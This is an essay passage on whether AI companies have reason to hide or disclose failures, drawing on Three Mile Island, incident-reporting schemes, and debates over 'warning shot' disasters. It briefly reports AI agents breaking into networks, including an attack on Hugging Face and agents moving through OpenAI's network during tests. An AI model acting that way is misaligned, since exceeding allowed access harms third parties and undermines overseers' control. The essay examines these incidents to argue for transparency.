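Fear of a backlash gives a company more reason to prevent failures, but also to hide them. Suppose a company's AI agents have broken into a stranger's network and nobody outside the company knows. In this invented example, disclosing the break-in would cost the company $2 billion. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance of discovery, and the cover-up would then triple the cost to $6 billion. Silence would cost $1.2 billion on average, which is less than disclosure. If the chance of discovery were 50%, silence would cost $3 billion on average, and disclosure would be cheaper.

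Fear of bankruptcy makes some companies careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy costs a company's owners their future profits as well as what they already have. The company may take even more care than is efficient if the most likely cause of bankruptcy is a claim for damages, but it takes too little if the most likely cause is poor sales. A company that can hide an accident, however, may avoid the claim.

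The lawsuit that followed the Three Mile Island accident was partly about a warning that the plant never received. In September 1977, 18 months before the accident, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators switched off the emergency cooling too soon. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, urged the company to alert its customers. Operators at Three Mile Island later made the same mistake.

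The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, sued Babcock & Wilcox for $4 billion. The two settled in January 1983, after almost three months of trial, for rebates of up to $37 million on goods and services over ten years, less than 1% of the claim (*Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1983).

Trout attributes the settlement to other nuclear operators, who wanted the bad publicity to stop. The two companies gave a different reason in a joint statement, which the York Daily Record reported and the local anti-nuclear group Three Mile Island Alert reprinted in its *Island Updates* (1983). They said that neither had proved the other caused the accident and that continuing the case would cost too much. Companies that had given in to pressure would be unlikely to announce it, but a stalled case and mounting legal bills could also explain the settlement,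 so it is weak evidence that the industry silenced anyone.

The settlement also came too late to keep everything secret. The NRC reviewed the trial record to see whether it changed the official understanding of the accident, according to its *Report of the Review of the Babcock and Wilcox-General Public Utilities* (1983). The trial had already embarrassed the owner. Three Mile Island Alert's *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates* quotes a report in The American Lawyer that the plant's operations chief had got someone else to take his licensing exam.

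The evidence of concealment at the plant itself is stronger. Federal prosecutors charged Metropolitan Edison, the subsidiary that ran it, with falsifying records of the reactor's coolant leak rate from October 1978 until the day of the accident. The false records let the reactor keep running when it should have shut down for repairs. The company pleaded guilty to one charge and did not contest six others. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, a congressional committee found that managers also gave officials a milder account during the accident than they themselves believed. Nobody needed to care about the industry's reputation to falsify records that kept one plant open, but caring about it would have been a further reason to keep quiet.

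Court settlements can hide technical faults for years. Public Citizen's *Public Interest Groups Reach Settlement to Unseal Court Documents* (1996) announced the release of documents alleging that the nuclear equipment maker Westinghouse had known its steam generators were prone to dangerous corrosion and cracking.

People can also leave problems unreported without meaning to deceive anyone. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), operators at Three Mile Island had got used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them, because the plant could not have functioned if they had treated each one as a possible crisis. AI companies run so many tests that their staff could easily slip into the same habit.

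In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) point out that an AI developer damages its reputation by reporting its own incidents, especially if it can't trust competitors to report theirs. Developers might all learn from each other's mistakes if everyone reported, but each does better by staying silent. Candour can also hurt a developer in court. Anthropic has told investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

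The best reply is to make concealment harder. Avin and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to report incidents. Until then, developers could report anonymously to a trusted third party. American pilots have had a similar way to report their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A system like this collects reports of near misses that no outsider would have discovered.

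California's 2025 law gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but its definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would exempt incidents during testing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a recommendation that developers decide ahead of time which events they must report. That would make it harder for staff to decide, after an embarrassing event, that it didn't need to be reported.

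Embedded evaluators would also raise the chance of discovery, as long as the company doesn't choose what they see. Higgins complains that OpenAI did not let METR examine the permissions and restrictions its agents had worked under.

### When restrictions are deserved

People who want AI development paused don't consider a shutdown a loss. If AI is as dangerous as they believe, a shutdown would correct a mistake, and a developer that worked to avoid it would help prolong the mistake.

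How much harm a restriction does depends on what it prevents. Suppose that after a disaster a government bans the training of new models for five years. Researchers need two years to correct the fault that caused the disaster, and training during that time would do more harm than good. The first two years of the ban are then worthwhile, so a developer weighing the harm of such a ban should count only the other three.

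The same correction changes the worked example of a release decision, in which a 30% chance of restrictions costing $2 trillion helped justify a 4.7-month delay. The table shows the best delay if the restrictions also prevented some harm.

| Harm the restrictions would prevent | Amount they add to the average loss from a failure | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600 billion | 4.7 months |
| $1,500 billion | $150 billion | 3.6 months |
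| $2,000 billion | Nothing | 3.0 months |
| $2,500 billion | −$150 billion | 2.2 months |

The third row omits the danger to the field, but the developer should still wait three months because of the harm to the public and the losses it would suffer itself. So someone who would welcome a shutdown can still want each release to be careful.

The last row has the stranger implication that the developer should test less because a disaster would bring good laws. That would make sense only if a disaster were the only way to get them. A developer that believes the laws are needed can ask for them now without hurting anybody.

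Some past restrictions were justified and others were not. Regulators were right to ground the Boeing 737 MAX despite Boeing's lost sales, because the aircraft had crashed twice for the same reason. Germany's nuclear closures, by contrast, cost many times more than the benefit that economists could find in them. A justified restriction can also become unjustified if officials leave it in place after the danger has passed.

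People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a developer is a poor judge of which restrictions on its own business are excessive. It could make its judgement more believable by saying, before any disaster, which rules it would accept and what evidence would justify lifting them. If it complained about the rules after a disaster, governments could compare those complaints with what it said when it had less to lose.

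Chakravorti raises a related problem about whose losses companies count. Anthropic's prospectus covers job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe, but only as risks to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He has an interest in the idea because he runs a register of 103 AI risks that such a statement could draw on. Still, a developer that wants the public to accept protecting the field as a reason for delay should be able to show that the public, and not only its shareholders, would lose something if the field shrank.

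### Would a small disaster do some good?

*AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, gives a stark version of the case for letting warning shots happen. In its example, a rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. It would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

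The three philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because they find the conclusion highly implausible but the argument seems sound and is hard to refute. They accept some safety measures, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time. They define the failure in their argument as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, although they say other definitions would also work.

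Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways to resist the argument. Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people, and that near-perfection gets harder to achieve, like hitting a shrinking bullseye, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if safety and danger stayed level on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety, and the later that happened, the worse it would be.

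Others reject the second premise because they think the fall can be softened, as with a net under a cliff. Cappelen and colleagues think the same human weaknesses would limit these measures, and that some harm, such as death, cannot be undone. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because a climber can use them to go up and can also grab one as she falls. Many AI safeguards are similarly useful in two ways. For example, a system that monitors agents can help a company run stronger ones and can also cut an attack short.

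The third way to resist the argument is to look beyond the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is a bigger one, but saving it is still right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They accept that this complicates their argument, but reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is inevitable, and that a small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one.

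Much depends on what follows the first failure, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose AI passes through three generations, and a failure would kill 10,000 people in the first, 100,000 in the second and 1 million in the third. In each of the first two generations, the chance of failure is 50% without safeguards and 10% with them.

| Assumption | Expected deaths without safeguards | Expected deaths with safeguards |
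|---|---|---|
| The third generation is certain to fail, and development ends after the first failure | 280,000 | 820,000 |
| The third generation is no more likely to fail than the others, and development ends after the first failure | 155,000 | 91,000 |
| The third generation is certain to fail, and development continues after every failure | 1,055,000 | 1,011,000 |

Safeguards do harm only in the first row. In this example, the argument works only if failure is certain and the world gives up AI after one disaster. Some people hope to learn from failure, and Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to each new climb. But a developer whose model fails still knows how to build it, unlike a climber, who has to start again from the ground after a fall.

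The argument is also weaker against delay than against safeguards. Safeguards help developers reach more powerful AI, as chalk helps a climber go higher. But if all developers put off training stronger models, AI will be less powerful at any given date, and the third premise no longer holds for a failure on that date. A delay that developers use to perfect a model before building a stronger one is more like a safeguard.

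Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, have disputed whether a disaster would end or seriously slow AI development. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), the pseudonymous contributor lc imagined a large technology company selling an AI agent that people install in infrastructure and military equipment, where it kills many people. Politicians compete to condemn the company, it closes its AI research, and Congress creates a body like the FDA to approve new systems. When another commenter objected that banning clusters of AI chips would wipe out a lot of computing unrelated to AI, lc answered that Congress had accepted a similar loss of growth with nuclear power.

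Rob Bensinger, another contributor, thought the title was too confident. In his view, a disaster could slow AI down or speed it up, and nobody knows which. He did not expect a disaster to make a civilisation that was failing badly at AI safety handle it well, and lc agreed.

Other commenters expected rules that would not address the danger. One noted that the reaction against nuclear technology had affected power stations but left weapons programmes largely alone. Similarly, a government might stop ordinary people from buying powerful chips while the big laboratories carried on. Another thought the most advanced projects would close and less careful ones would replace them, in other countries or in secret. A third pointed out that experts might argue for a year over whether AI had caused the disaster, and by then the public would have lost interest.

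A commenter called Bucky agreed that a large disaster would bring strong rules, but worried that a small one would not, and that weaker AI systems would mostly cause small ones. The attack on Hugging Face fits that prediction so far. It frightened many people but did little damage, and by early December Congress had passed none of the bills whose sponsors cited it. The attack does not test lc's claim, which was about a disaster with many deaths.

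A failure would therefore be a useful warning shot only if it were bad enough to change policy, small enough to survive, and clear enough that people agreed on the cause, and if sensible laws followed. That combination is unlikely. Nobody can control how severe the failure will be, and the people it hurt would not have consented to it. Governments can also act on a danger before it has killed anyone. The United States began its atomic bomb programme partly because it feared a German one, years before anyone had detonated such a weapon.

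Developers also don't need to allow more accidents in order to learn from them. A valve that stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977 hurt nobody and revealed the fault that would later wreck Three Mile Island, but Three Mile Island's operators never heard about it. If developers reported the failures that happen despite every precaution, including failures in tests, they would learn many of the same lessons without leaving known faults in place.

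### Do warnings serve the companies that give them?

Another objection is that AI companies profit from raising alarm about AI. Higgins recalls Michael Dalton of OpenAI telling a hacking conference that the attack on Hugging Face was a "watershed moment for computer security". Higgins thinks journalists who repeat such claims make industry capture more likely, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them.

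Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. A hypothetical safety rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million. Trout describes a more general result from the economist Daniel Spulber, that when the law holds companies with different costs to one standard of care, it also shifts business between them. A company that already has hundreds of safety researchers might gain from a rule that makes every developer hire them.

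Good drafting can prevent much of this. California's 2025 law applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Open-weight models are harder to treat fairly, because their developers could not fully comply with the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to suspend a model on government orders. That duty would suit companies that keep their best models on their own servers. It might still be justified, because the inability to recall a dangerous model is a real problem, but lawmakers should not take advice only from those companies.

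Warnings might also cause the backlash they predict. If executives keep saying that their products could bring disaster, voters may conclude that the government should stop them. Such warnings can also annoy politicians who want faster progress, as Anthropic's quarrel with Trump shows.

The 2026 elections suggest that executives' warnings were not the main source of public hostility. Candidates talked mostly about jobs, children and electricity bills, which people could worry about without being warned by Amodei. The warnings probably influenced politicians more than the public. But if the danger is real, keeping quiet only postpones the reaction, and people are likely to be angrier when they learn that the companies knew about it.

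A company's motive doesn't determine whether its warning is true. A tobacco company that warned against a rival's cigarettes would be self-interested but correct. Outsiders can learn more from what the company is willing to give up. A developer that asks for rules that would restrict it as much as its competitors, and follows them before it has to, is easier to believe than one that warns of catastrophe but keeps to its release schedule.

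### Would the company do it in secret?

Asking whether a company would take the same precaution if no one could ever learn of the failure can help distinguish protecting people from protecting appearances. The company would still have reason to repair a dangerous fault, since the fault would hurt just as many people in secret. But a confidential settlement that keeps a fault out of the newspapers has no purpose unless somebody might find out.

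The question also helps identify precautions that a company may be neglecting. Chakravorti describes a fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands, and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI. Harms like these can go unnoticed for years and are unlikely to get frontier AI banned, so a developer that cared only about protecting the field would have little reason to prevent them.

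A precaution can fail the test and still be justified. The driving software in the earlier example would save about 17 lives a month, but it might kill 50 people in one night and get every driverless car taken off the road. If nobody could learn of the crashes, the company should release the software at once, so a delay fails the test. Only the lives that would be lost under an excessive ban can justify the delay. The company should say so openly and show its estimate, because protecting the field this way means that some people will die while it waits.

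In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw an alert about agents moving through the company's network but let the tests continue. Stopping the tests would have been right even if Hugging Face had never found out who attacked it.
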